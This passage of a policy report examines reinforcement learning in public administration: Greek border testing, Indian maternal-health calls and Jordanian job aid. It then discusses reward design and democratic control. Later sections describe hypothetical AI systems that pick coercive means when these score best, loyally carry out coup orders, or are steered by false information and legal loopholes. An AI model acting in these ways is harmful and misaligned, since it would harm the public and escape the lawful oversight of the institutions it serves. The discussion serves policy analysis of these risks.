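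About 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the estimates for countries with few arrivals were uncertain. The system gave each type of traveller a risk score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it. A type with a moderate but poorly known rate could therefore get some tests that would otherwise have gone to a type known to be somewhat riskier. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so the system also accounted for pending tests to avoid over-testing types it would soon know more about. Bastani and colleagues call this RL, and it is the bandit kind because testing a passenger today barely changes who lands tomorrow.

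In August and September, about 42,000 forms came in each day and health workers tested about 17% of arriving households. Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, arrivals fell, tests became less scarce and the ratio fell to 1.36. Eva would have no advantage over random testing if a country could test everybody.

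Random testing is an easier benchmark for Eva to beat than a rule that uses the same forms and staff but targets people by the published figures for their country of origin. Eva found between 1.25 and 1.45 times as many infections as three such rules in the peak season, and between 1.09 and 1.14 times as many in October. The published figures were poor predictors of infection among travellers. Models that used them to sort countries into high and low risk scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reported cases also typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers.

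Greece kept no airport on random testing as a comparison, so all these ratios are estimates that the team worked out from Eva's own results by weighting, much as the EPA could with its inspections. Suppose 1,000 people land and there are 200 tests. Eva tests 150 of the 200 passengers of type A and finds six infections, and it tests 50 of the 800 passengers of type B and finds one. Under random testing everybody would have had a 20% chance of a test. The chance under Eva was 75% for type A and 6.25% for type B, so the estimate for random testing is

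$$6 \times \frac{0.20}{0.75} + 1 \times \frac{0.20}{0.0625} = 1.6 + 3.2 = 4.8$$

infections, against the seven that Eva found. The calculation works only if every type has some chance of a test, which is another use for exploration. It is also sensitive, since here the single case in type B counts for twice as much as the six in type A.

The estimates come from the people who designed the system, although *Nature* later published the work after peer review. They also count infections caught at the border, not how many people in Greece stayed healthy as a result, which is much harder to measure.

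### Calling mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only a few hundred women a week to keep them in the programme, so a bandit algorithm built with researchers from Google and Harvard chooses whom to call.

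It is a "restless" bandit, so called because the women's situations change even when nobody calls them. Each woman is a small MDP with two states. In a given week she counts as listening if she stays on at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and the system then receives a reward of 1. Women are ranked by the Whittle index, the smallest payment for *not* calling a woman that would make a planner indifferent between calling her and leaving her alone. If a call changes nothing for a woman who already listens, the index for a woman who has stopped works out as

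$$W = \frac{\gamma\,(p_1 - p_0)}{1 - \gamma\,(s - p_0)}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that she listens next week if someone calls, $p_0$ is the chance if nobody does, and $s$ is the chance that a woman who listens this week also listens next week. The top line is the difference the call makes. The bottom line accounts for how long the difference lasts, which isn't long for a woman who would soon have come back anyway. With $s = 0.9$ and a weekly discount factor of 0.95, three imaginary women compare as follows:

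| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Index, in extra weeks of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A predictive system that ranked women by their risk of staying away would put C first, but the bandit calls A because a call does the most good there.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week randomised trial with 23,003 women. One group got no extra calls. In a second group, staff made about 225 calls a week in order of enrolment, and in a third they made the same number to women the bandit chose. Listening fell in all three groups. In the group without extra calls, the fall added up to 1,944 lost woman-weeks. Calls to the women the bandit chose prevented 622 of these, or 32%, while calls in order of enrolment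 prevented 101, or 5%, which could easily be chance.

The evidence is weaker when the bandit is compared directly with a simple queue, which is the comparison a non-profit or ministry needs when choosing between them. The bandit group had 28% fewer losses than the queue group, with a p-value of 0.098. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Mate and colleagues count that as significant, but it does not meet the usual threshold of one in twenty. The benefit was also modest, at about one extra week of listening for every two and a half calls.

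This bandit learned from the earlier records of 4,238 women and didn't explore while it ran. The researchers had grouped these women into 40 clusters because any one woman provides too little data to learn from. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes further field tests in January and May 2022, each using a model trained on the records of the previous test, so the learning took place from one group of women to the next.

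ARMMAN has used the system in its regular work since April 2022, and Verma and colleagues say it has benefited over 350,000 mothers. They also describe a second trial, with 9,000 women, that compared two methods of training the model. The older method trains it to predict each woman's behaviour as accurately as possible, then ranks the women. The newer method trains it directly on how much listening the resulting calls would preserve, so prediction errors matter only if they change who gets a call. The older method prevented 181 of 1,765 losses, and the newer one prevented 560, or nearly a third.

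The result is good for the new method but worrying for the old one, which prevented 10% of losses, down from 32% in 2021, even though staff were calling a larger share of the women each week. A ministry that had bought the old system after the first trial might have got a third of the benefit it expected.

Listening is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that can't be measured directly. To see whether health behaviour changed too, the project surveyed mothers three months after their due dates, as part of a study of 34,453 women. Among mothers who had received a call, 31% were taking calcium tablets, against 24% of comparable mothers who had not (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). Interviewers didn't know which group a woman belonged to, which reduces the risk of bias. But they completed only 1,554 of 3,024 attempted interviews, and they asked about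 many health topics, so a few differences of this size could arise by chance. Mothers who had received a call also scored better on a question about their baby's birth weight, but the "correct" answer was 2.5 kilograms or more, so it is hard to tell whether the score reflects what mothers knew or how heavy their babies were.

The comparison group also consisted of women the system would have chosen, but nobody called them. So the survey is evidence that a call helps the women the system picks, but it can't show that the system picks better than a queue would.

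### Job seekers in Jordan

In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested ways to help Syrian refugees and local people in Jordan find work. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran the experiment and offered participants a small cash grant, information or psychological support.

The researchers adapted Thompson sampling, a common bandit method that gives each option a share of participants equal to the current probability that it is the best. Their "tempered" version reserves part of the sample to be split equally among the options. Suppose there are four options, including no help, and a fifth of the sample is reserved. If cash has a 70% chance of being best for some group of people, then 61% of them get cash ($0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.05$), while an option with almost no chance of being best still goes to about 5%. Participants do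 better than under an equal split, and the researchers can still measure what each option does.

*An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* found that the immediate effects on employment were close to zero, but that matching the type of help to the person raised employment by one percentage point. That was a 20% gain, which implies that only about 5% of people would otherwise have been in work. After four months, however, cash had a sizeable effect on Syrians' employment and earnings. A learner rewarded only for jobs found early on would have had little basis for continuing the grants. The equal split gives some protection against this because it keeps enough participants in every option for researchers to measure the effects again later.

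Of these three projects, only Greece's was run by a government. The Indian project has the longest record. Its collaboration lasted until the summer of 2025, and related research has begun on maternal care in Uganda. Elsewhere, RL has spread mainly through business and engineering. The chapter on field use in Rawat's 2026 survey mostly covers recommendations, advertising auctions, pricing, stock control and physical systems.

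### Experimenting on the public

When an agency explores, it experiments on members of the public. Greece tested some travellers mainly because officials knew too little about people from their region, and those travellers had to give a sample and isolate for a day or two. A traveller could fairly object that Greece was using her for other people's benefit, and that it didn't test the passenger behind her, who came from the same town.

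When there aren't enough tests or calls to go round, somebody has to miss out. A lottery gives people with equal claims an equal chance, and nobody can improve their odds with bribes or flattery. Drawing lots also shows what works. Without the women who received no extra calls, ARMMAN could not have discovered that calling in order of enrolment did little. A government that imposes an untested rule on everyone is also experimenting, but it learns much less without a comparison group. An adaptive trial, like some clinical trials, can move people away from a poor option as evidence builds up.

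An agency can state in advance its reasons for using a random draw, which a lawyer may otherwise consider arbitrary. Henderson and colleagues note that some statutes require estimates for a whole population, which are hard to get without random sampling. The agency also has to explain its reasons well, because exploratory tests can look like waste. The Greek team used charts of the uncertainty in each estimate to show officials why the tests were needed.

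This justifies the random part of such a system better than the optimised part. Once a system has learned, it treats people differently by design. In the first week of the 2021 trial in India, all the women the bandit chose to call came from four of the 40 clusters, while the queue reached 20. A woman like C in the table would seldom get a call, although she may need the advice most. Her low index would come from the behaviour of other women who resemble her. ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, so *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes how researchers and public health experts tested for unfairness using education and income instead. Such a test can show who is losing out, but someone still has to decide whether the women who are easiest to persuade should come before those who are hardest to reach.

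How much exploration is acceptable also depends on what people stand to lose. The women in India had agreed to receive messages and calls, all of them kept getting the messages, and any of them could ask for a call. The travellers had less choice, but a test was only a small burden. Refusing some valid benefit claims to see what happened would be quite different, since the law entitles those people to the money. A benefits office could more reasonably randomise things that nobody has a right to, such as which claims it reviews first or who gets a telephone reminder.

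### Which tasks qualify

The Greek and Indian systems made many similar decisions, and the results were available within days. A bad allocation did limited harm before the next one could correct it. The people affected also had little reason or opportunity to game the system, unlike many people whom governments inspect. Henderson and colleagues describe how a group of similar firms could pool their money and fight every audit. Because audits of such firms would then rarely succeed, the learner would send fewer auditors and perhaps eventually stop auditing them altogether.

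Other candidates for RL do worse on one or more of these conditions:

| Decision | How often it recurs | Wait for a result | Harm from a mistake | Incentive to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which travellers to test | Thousands of times a day | Up to two days | A wasted test or a missed infection | Weak |
| Which mothers to call | Hundreds of times a week | A week | A wasted call | Very weak |
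| Which help to offer a job seeker | Once per person | Months, for cash | Months without useful help | Weak |
| Which local governments to audit | In yearly batches | Up to several years | Corruption continues | Strong |
| When to repair a bridge | Once a year per bridge | Years | High costs, possibly danger | Weak |
| What tax rates to set | About once a year | Years | Losses across the country | Strong |

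Audits of local government are narrow and their results are measurable, but they do not meet two of the conditions, so being narrow and measurable is not enough to make a task suitable.

Greece let its border-testing system, Eva, decide how many travellers of each type to test, but people decided which countries to "grey-list". Travellers from a grey-listed country had to show a negative test before they came. Grey-listing cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39%, and Greece had to announce it a week ahead. Eva estimated which countries had become risky enough to list, and the COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decisions, listing ten countries over the summer. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the early warnings kept out further infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught at the border. In theory, they could have calculated the best point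 at which to list a country, but they found it hard to get officials to say how much lost travel they would accept to avoid an infection. Without that figure, the system had no reward to maximise for grey-listing.

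## The case that choosing means is itself politics

Greek officials couldn't say how much lost travel they would accept to avoid one infection, yet they grey-listed ten countries in a summer. On one view, this is how political judgement normally works, rather than a sign of poor preparation, because people find out what they value by choosing between actual courses of action. If that is right, a government that delegates the choice of means also gives away part of its choice of ends.

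### Lindblom and Simon

*The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, he would first have to work out the relative value of full employment, reasonable profits, protecting small savings and avoiding a stock market crash. In practice, he aims for level prices, takes a few other goals such as employment into account, and ignores the rest.

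Lack of time is only part of the reason. Lindblom also describes an administrator who must move tenants out of tenements due for demolition. He wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, avoid friction in the neighbourhoods that receive them, and use persuasion where he can. Ranking these aims wouldn't help, because the importance of each depends on how far he has already achieved the others. But he can compare a plan that clears the buildings a month sooner with one that finds homes for twenty more families. When he chooses, he makes a trade-off he could not have stated beforehand and that may not suit the next building.

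An RL system would need those trade-offs in its reward before it started. Fixed weights would trade one aim against another at the same rate for every building. A designer could let the weights vary, but even four aims with ten levels each would give 10,000 combinations to value in advance.

A further difficulty is that people can support the same policy for conflicting reasons. In Lindblom's example, American liberals supported expanding old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare, while conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. Both sides could vote for the same bill, but they might never have agreed on a reward function for it.

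*Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment of Lindblom's essay, concludes that the evidence for his critique has grown stronger since 1959, but that his full strategy of small, loosely coordinated steps has almost disappeared. The strategy's main rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields, often alongside optimisation. So an agency can optimise parts of its work while still working out its purposes by muddling through.

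Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later helped to found AI research, gave the opposing view its best-known defence in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He separated "value judgments", which lead towards the choice of final goals, from "factual judgments", which concern how to carry them out. We can test by observation whether a rent subsidy will house 1,000 people, but not whether housing them matters more than repairing a bridge. Simon thought that in a democracy, elected bodies should decide questions of value as far as possible. The distinction protects voters, since an expert who presents a preference as a finding takes a decision that belongs to them. It also seems to leave machines an obvious role in making the factual judgments.

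But Simon distinguished the factual part of each decision from the value part, and he knew that this does not divide ends from means. He accepted that ends and means usually can't be completely separated in practice, because each means has other consequences that people care about. One can therefore accept Simon's distinction and also agree with Lindblom that the value part isn't finished before the options appear. Supporters of delegation need the stronger claim that politicians can finish the value part first, which Simon's argument doesn't establish. *Are proverbs really so bad?* describes a later complaint that Simon's influence led public administration as a discipline to ignore value-laden questions altogether.

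### A thousand fewer people on the street

Suppose a city wants 1,000 fewer people sleeping on its streets, and two programmes would each achieve this for 10 million. One subsidises rents. The other has the police drive people to a site outside the city and stop them from coming back. If the reward counts only rough sleepers in the city and public money spent, the two programmes score the same. If forced relocation becomes 1% cheaper, a system trained on that reward will choose it.

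The city could have written a better reward that counted people housed. That would deal with the police vans, but it would not distinguish a subsidised flat from a compulsory place in a dormitory with a curfew, since both count as housing. Finer measures of the result will catch more cases, but policies with the same result can still differ in how the government treats people, which is a large part of the policy for those affected.

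Supporters can reply that the city should add constraints. RL has a standard form for this, the constrained MDP, in which the system looks for the decision rule that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of forced removals in period $t$, and $d$ is the largest discounted total the city will tolerate on average. Setting $d$ to zero bans removals, because a number that can't be negative averages zero only if it is always zero.

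A programmer may find it easier to subtract a penalty from the reward than to ban forced removals, but with a penalty the city permits coercion whenever it saves enough money. Subsidies and forced removals each cost 10,000 per person. A penalty of 2,000 per removal raises the cost the system counts to 12,000, so it chooses subsidies. If rents then rise and a subsidy costs 12,500, the system will start removing people. A ban would prevent this however much subsidies cost.

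So a ban solves the problem as stated, and the law restrains human officials in much the same way. But whoever writes the ban has to judge a means unacceptable however well it serves the goal, and that is a value judgement about means. They also have to judge means that nobody has thought of yet. A system that is banned from removing people might drive them out with fines for sleeping in doorways, or close the canteens that bring them into the centre.

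A general ban on coercion would cover more of these cases, but somebody would have to decide whether a fine is coercive, or whether a free bus ticket is coercive when a police officer hands it over at two in the morning. Courts and officials usually settle such questions after seeing the particular measure, much as Lindblom thought people settle their values.

The city could avoid most of this by shortening the list of actions. If the system may only set the size of the rent subsidy, it can't remove anyone. But then the council has chosen the means, and the machine only calculates an amount. That is a reasonable use of a machine, and it is much closer to the cautious proposals for narrow tasks than to Sætra's technocracy.

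### Who writes the list

Somebody has to decide which actions an RL system may take and what it can observe. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* that these choices carry political power of their own. In one of their examples, an RL system manages a fishery. It observes the size of one fish stock, sets a quota and receives the catch as its reward.

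Some invented numbers show how much depends on this description. Suppose the waters can support 10,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of $N$ tonnes grows each year by

$$0.4\,N\left(1-\frac{N}{10{,}000}\right).$$

Growth is highest, at 1,000 tonnes a year, when the stock is 5,000 tonnes. A system that maximised the long-run catch without discounting would hold the stock there. Suppose the local seals need a stock of at least 7,000 tonnes, and the designers require the system to maintain it. The sustainable catch then falls to 840 tonnes a year. A trawler owner and a conservationist will disagree about whether the model should include the seals, but someone has already decided this by the time training starts.

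The designers could also let the system close areas of the sea instead of setting a quota. Closing the inshore waters might produce the same total catch as closing the deep water, but small boats would bear the loss. Chapman and colleagues ask who would be accountable for a rule that helps one group of users at another's expense when the reward doesn't reflect the difference.

They adapt the political theorist Steven Lukes's account of power, which includes the power to make decisions, the power to set the agenda and, at the deepest level, the power to shape what people take for granted. They call this last kind "world-making", and they think whoever defines the states and actions of an RL system holds some of it. A climate projection leaves open what to do, whereas an RL system needs a list of possible measures from the start. In the simulation they discuss, the list was a carbon tax, subsidies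 for renewable energy and the protection of nature. A technology company that supplies the software has a financial interest in what goes on such a list, and can influence it even when ministers keep the final decision.

Chapman and colleagues admit that powerful groups framed environmental problems to suit themselves long before RL. They think RL makes this worse because its decision rules are harder to question than a simpler model's. If a fish stock collapsed, the developer might also escape liability by blaming what the system had learned after it left the laboratory. They recommend involving affected communities in framing the problem, keeping code and training records open, and deciding in advance who is responsible. Since agencies had hardly begun to use RL this way, the paper explains how a company could bias the options but gives no example of a company doing so.

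### When the tax machine works

The fishery and the homelessness programme could go wrong because someone left something out. Mökander and Schroeder consider the harder case in which a country has agreed on its goal and the machine achieves it. They conclude, partly from the AI Economist's simulations, that a machine-like tax system that promotes equality is possible. They see such a system as a further stage of rationalisation, Weber's term for the process behind calculable bureaucracy. In their view, the remaining objections don't depend on any malfunction and would grow as the systems improved.

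One objection is that pursuing a single goal shuts out others. A system that maximises equality gives no weight to people's freedom to use their earnings as they choose, unless somebody adds it. A measure of equality can also improve without helping anyone. If two people have incomes of 20,000 and 60,000, their Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality towards 1, is 0.25. If the system taxes the richer person down to 20,000 and wastes the money, the index falls to 0 and nobody is better off. Mökander and Schroeder would therefore add a safeguard, such as a rule that puts the welfare of the worst-off first, but choosing that rule is also a political decision.

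Mökander and Schroeder also worry about taxpayers' sense of obligation to each other. A system that learns how much it can extract from each group treats its members as sources of revenue. Research they cite on Sweden and the United States finds that people obey the law more willingly where rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. Americans dislike paying tax partly because they suspect that others benefit more from exemptions. Mökander and Schroeder think automation could help by removing arbitrary exemptions. But a tax system that keeps experimenting on different groups might revive that suspicion, because taxpayers would have good reason to ask which group they were in.

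Their last objection bears most directly on the split between ends and means. To raise its reward, the system would learn how to change taxpayers' attitudes as well as their payments. As voters, those taxpayers would then help choose next year's goal, so the means would be shaping the ends even though every politician had kept to the division of labour.

Mökander and Schroeder also see a benefit, because a government that uses such a system has to write its goals down, and the public can then argue about them. This helps when politicians hide behind vague language, but it works less well for agreements like the one on old-age insurance, which depended on nobody having to write the goal down. Their thought experiment also assumes a consensus on inequality that they consider highly unlikely, so it is more useful for understanding the drawbacks of success than for judging how often a government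 would face them.

### Opacity and consent

Danaher, whose objection to opacity Sætra tried to answer, calls rule by algorithms "algocracy". He argues that legitimate government requires procedures that people can understand and take part in, and that opaque algorithms threaten both, even if they produce good results. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues instead that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations that rulers owe to the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for instance, may break a duty to explain herself. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so the standards people apply to human rulers carry less force against them.

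The paper concludes only that opponents of rule by algorithm need a better argument, not that such rule is legitimate. They could argue that the duties stay with the minister who installed the system. They could also rely less on opacity, since forced relocation and leaving the seals out of the fishery would both remain objectionable even if every citizen could read the code.

Opacity still matters in practice, because people can only fight a decision they can see. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, illustrate this with American lending. When lenders refused credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, anybody could see the discrimination on a map. Individual credit scores later made such disparities harder to see and to oppose collectively. Some newer models use signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.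 Governments often ignored complaints about the older categories, but people could at least organise around them because they were visible.

Public opinion offers a partial test of whether citizens care who chooses. In April 2019, researchers ran an online experiment on the European Union's budget with 572 members of a German survey panel. Everyone saw the same budget. One group read that EU politicians had decided it, another that an AI system would decide it alone, and a third that an AI system would propose it and politicians would pass it. Participants then rated the process and its result on five-point scales. The table gives the differences from the group with politicians alone:

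| What participants rated | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | No clear difference | −0.22 |
| Agreement with the decision | No clear difference | −0.35 |

The researchers had expected AI to score better than politicians on results, but it scored worse, even though the budget was identical. Admiration for the existing process does not explain this, since participants gave politicians alone only 1.90 out of 5 on citizens' chance to take part, and the score fell further when a machine was added.

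The experiment is weaker evidence against letting machines choose means than it looks. The panel was not representative of Germany, let alone the EU. More importantly, participants read about goals for the budget, such as better transport links and environmental protection, but not about how the AI system would judge the best way to divide the money. They learned only that it used all available data to deliver "optimal results". No group read that elected politicians would define "optimal" and leave the rest to a machine, so participants may have been rejecting a machine that set its own priorities.

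People also seem readier to accept automation in decisions about individuals. In *In AI we trust?*, Araujo, Helberger and colleagues (2020) gave a national sample of 958 people scenarios from the media, health and the courts. Participants were generally worried about automated decisions, but they often rated specific ones at least as highly as a human expert's. An expert's accuracy is less relevant to dividing an EU budget, which means deciding between groups with competing claims. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke examine a more realistic comparison for energy policy, between people deciding alone and people deciding with AI support.

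### Officials already make these choices

Supporters of delegation have a strong reply, because legislatures already hand value choices to people nobody elected. A law may require "safe" air or "reasonable" charges and leave an agency to decide how many illnesses or how much profit that allows. Since 1928 the US Supreme Court has let Congress delegate this way if it supplies an "intelligible principle". A reward function is far more exact than that. If choosing means is politics, unelected officials already engage in politics, and a machine with an exact goal might do less of it.

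Front-line workers have discretion too. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have too many cases, and the rules don't settle every one, so they develop routines for deciding whom to help first and when to overlook a breach. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the public policy that people actually experience. For example, a city's policy on rough sleeping consists partly of how its police officers treat the people they find sleeping outside.

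Some see this as a reason to automate. Mökander and Schroeder discuss *Rule by Automation*, an article in which Sparks and Jayaram argue that removing discretion frees people from the arbitrary will of officials and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. A claimant who has depended on a caseworker's mood will understand the appeal. Mökander and Schroeder agree with much of the argument but add that uneven enforcement has softened the effect of many laws. If a government enforced all its rules as efficiently as possible, people might discover that they didn't want some of them.

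The rejoinder defeats any claim that values enter government only through elections, but it does not show that a machine and an official receive the same discretion when a legislature delegates. An exact reward fixes the weight of everything it includes and gives no weight to anything else, while a vague instruction lets an official consider a harm that nobody listed. Sparks and Jayaram distrust that freedom, and officials have abused it. City governments run entirely by people have cleared slums and moved the residents against their will.

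An official can discover while pursuing a goal that the goal was wrong. A housing officer told to get 1,000 people off the streets may realise that relocating them would be cheapest, and can go back to the council before anyone is moved. The council can then say that it never meant that, and the law may require whoever goes ahead to give reasons. An RL system of the kind described at the start of this report has no such step. Its designers could add one by requiring it to submit each new kind of measure for approval, but then the council would be choosing the means again.

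## The case that delegation endangers democratic control

Suppose the council hears that relocation is the cheapest way to clear its streets and tells its housing officer to go ahead. She can still refuse, or stall until a journalist or a judge finds out. Some critics of delegation think her ability to resist is the most important thing a government would lose by giving her job to a machine. They worry more as machines become more reliable, because they think the danger comes from whoever gives the instructions, and a reliable machine would carry them out.

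### Refusing an order

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and troops set out for parliament. Special forces helicopters needed permission to enter Seoul's airspace. A colonel refused it three times because nobody had given him a clear mission, which delayed the troops by more than 40 minutes, according to The Diplomat (2025). The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, did send soldiers to parliament, but said he defied an order to drag lawmakers out, which he judged "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The lawmakers voted down martial law within hours.

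Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) uses these commanders to illustrate a check that AI could remove. Governments are accountable partly because officials and soldiers can refuse or delay unlawful orders. If AI systems replace those people, nobody is left to do so. Much AI safety work tries to make systems do what their principals intend, a principal being the person or body a system takes instructions from. But a system that does this faithfully will serve a bad principal as well as a good one, and Forethought points out that "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic".

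Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, develop the argument furthest. Even dictators need the cooperation of enough soldiers, civil servants and workers. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An army of machines loyal to one person would make human soldiers' consent unnecessary. That army might not need to be large, since ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small forces have won when they could keep the rest of the military from intervening.

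The machine coup is a forecast, unlike the past coups and refusals. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it would take AI far more capable than any that existed then, and that in most of their scenarios governments and armies would also have to adopt it widely. Governments have begun to use AI in military operations. Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in the conflict with Iran. The reports describe AI assisting soldiers, not replacing them.

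A machine that chooses how to carry out public policy could threaten democracy even without weapons. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff, and Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to let leaders use these powers selectively against opponents. A president who wants the tax office to harass opposition donors must now find inspectors willing to do it, any of whom could tell a newspaper. If an RL system chose whom to audit, a small change to its reward might be enough to target those donors.

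Replacing many officials with copies of one system can also make unlawful orders more likely to succeed. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The order succeeds about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). If 20 copies of one system have the same 10% chance of refusing but always reach the same decision, it succeeds 90% of the time. To block such orders as often as the officials do, the system would have to refuse about 88% of them. Officials influence each other too, and coup plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, so the real gap is probably smaller.

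### People obey too

Human officials also carry out abuses, as some did in South Korea. Soldiers and police blockaded parliament, and lawmakers had to break through. Weeks after parliament impeached Yoon, presidential security forces obeyed his orders and illegally resisted his arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Kwak described his refusal after martial law had failed, when he had good reason to stress it.

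Forethought says the refusals "probably prevented a greater catastrophe", but that is a judgement about what would have happened without them. Delury, in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the country's recovery to citizens, lawmakers and judges acting together. So the case is good evidence that officials sometimes refuse, but weaker evidence that their refusal decides the outcome.

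Still, a person who obeys an unlawful order risks prosecution, while a machine does not. Michigan Public (2025) reported that many of Yoon's subordinates faced prosecution a year later. An officer who has seen this has a reason to hesitate next time, and a leader who replaces officers with machines does not have to overcome that hesitation.

### Machines that refuse

Developers could try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Forethought supports work on "law-following AI", which would train government systems to obey the law and not only their instructions. Such a system might do better than people in one respect, because a leader couldn't get around its refusal by finding a more obliging officer or threatening someone's pension.

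But the system would have to know what the law requires just when people disagree about it most. One charge against Yoon concerned press guidance that falsely defended martial law. The lower court acquitted him because it thought presidential secretaries still had to do their duties when an instruction rested on false information. The Seoul High Court convicted him in April 2026, reasoning that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, as The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports. The courts had months to consider the question and still disagreed, and a machine might have to decide it within seconds.

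A leader could also deceive an AI system with false information, since Davidson and colleagues expect such systems to know less about the situation around them than people do. If developers train a system to follow the letter of the law, a leader could use another AI to search for a loophole that no soldier would take seriously. The colonel in Seoul refused because the helicopters had no clear mission, but an AI adviser could have written him one in a moment. The designers of an RL system would have to write the law in as constraints, like the one that banned forced removals, and define each breach in advance.

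Supporters of automation have a better answer, which is that machines keep records. Forethought accepts that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" and leave a trail that other systems can search for suspicious behaviour. A conversation between a president and a general may leave no trace. One charge against Yoon was that he directed an army commander to delete records from secure military phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*.

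That charge also shows the weakness of relying on records, since whoever controls a log may be able to erase it. Forethought therefore wants the law to require logs of government AI use and to treat them as federal records. At present, contracts often forbid the supplier to keep data, and much of the most dangerous use is secret. The advantage also applies mainly to agents built on language models, because an RL system's log would show which taxpayers it chose to audit but not necessarily why. Reviewing logs afterwards helps most when misuse takes many steps, but Davidson and colleagues warn that in a military system one bad response might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

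### A state that needs its citizens less

Citizens could also lose control without a coup or even a bad leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that elections are only one reason why states serve their citizens. States also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. That need has encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights, even in some autocracies. The paper cites South Korea as one of the countries where such investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

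If machines did most of the work, a government would have less financial incentive to look after its people. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If it neglects schools until people earn and spend 10% less, it loses 8% of its revenue. If those taxes supply only 10% of its revenue and the rest comes from AI companies, the same neglect loses it 1%. The government could share the new wealth, but people would then depend on it for their income, which would increase its power over them while their influence over it was shrinking.

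The observed evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live largely on oil or similar income and can use it to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite. Citizens who pay little tax also take less part in politics. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison, but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries better show that people can lose political influence while living fairly well. The paper proposes taxing AI before governments lose their reason to help citizens. Such a tax could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state more dependent on revenue from machines.

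However, elections may keep a government responsive to voters after it stops depending on them economically, at least where elections were already well established. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people supply little labour, yet politicians court them because they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. A government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would also lose less by restricting their rights. This is a long-range forecast. The paper suggests ways to track it, such as measuring the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in policymaking and the courts, but its argument so far is based on historical analogy and the incentives that states face.

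### Losing the ability to go back

A country that regretted delegation would need people who could take over again. Kulveit and colleagues describe how they could disappear before the machines are ready. When a job looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it, and people have less reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment" and describe it for the economy as a whole, but it could happen in a finance ministry too. If the ministry expects a machine to set tax rates and stops hiring, and 10% of its tax experts leave each year, only about a third will remain after a decade, and they will have spent years approving decisions instead of making them.

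Sætra made a working human backup a condition of his technocracy, but it would decay faster than his other conditions. A ministry could protect it by giving staff a random share of cases to decide without the machine, which would also show whether the machine was doing better. But this costs money every year, and a finance minister looking for savings may cut it after the machine has worked well for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues also expect countries that keep people in charge of defence and economic planning to fall behind those that don't, so a country might be able to return to human control only if its rivals did too.

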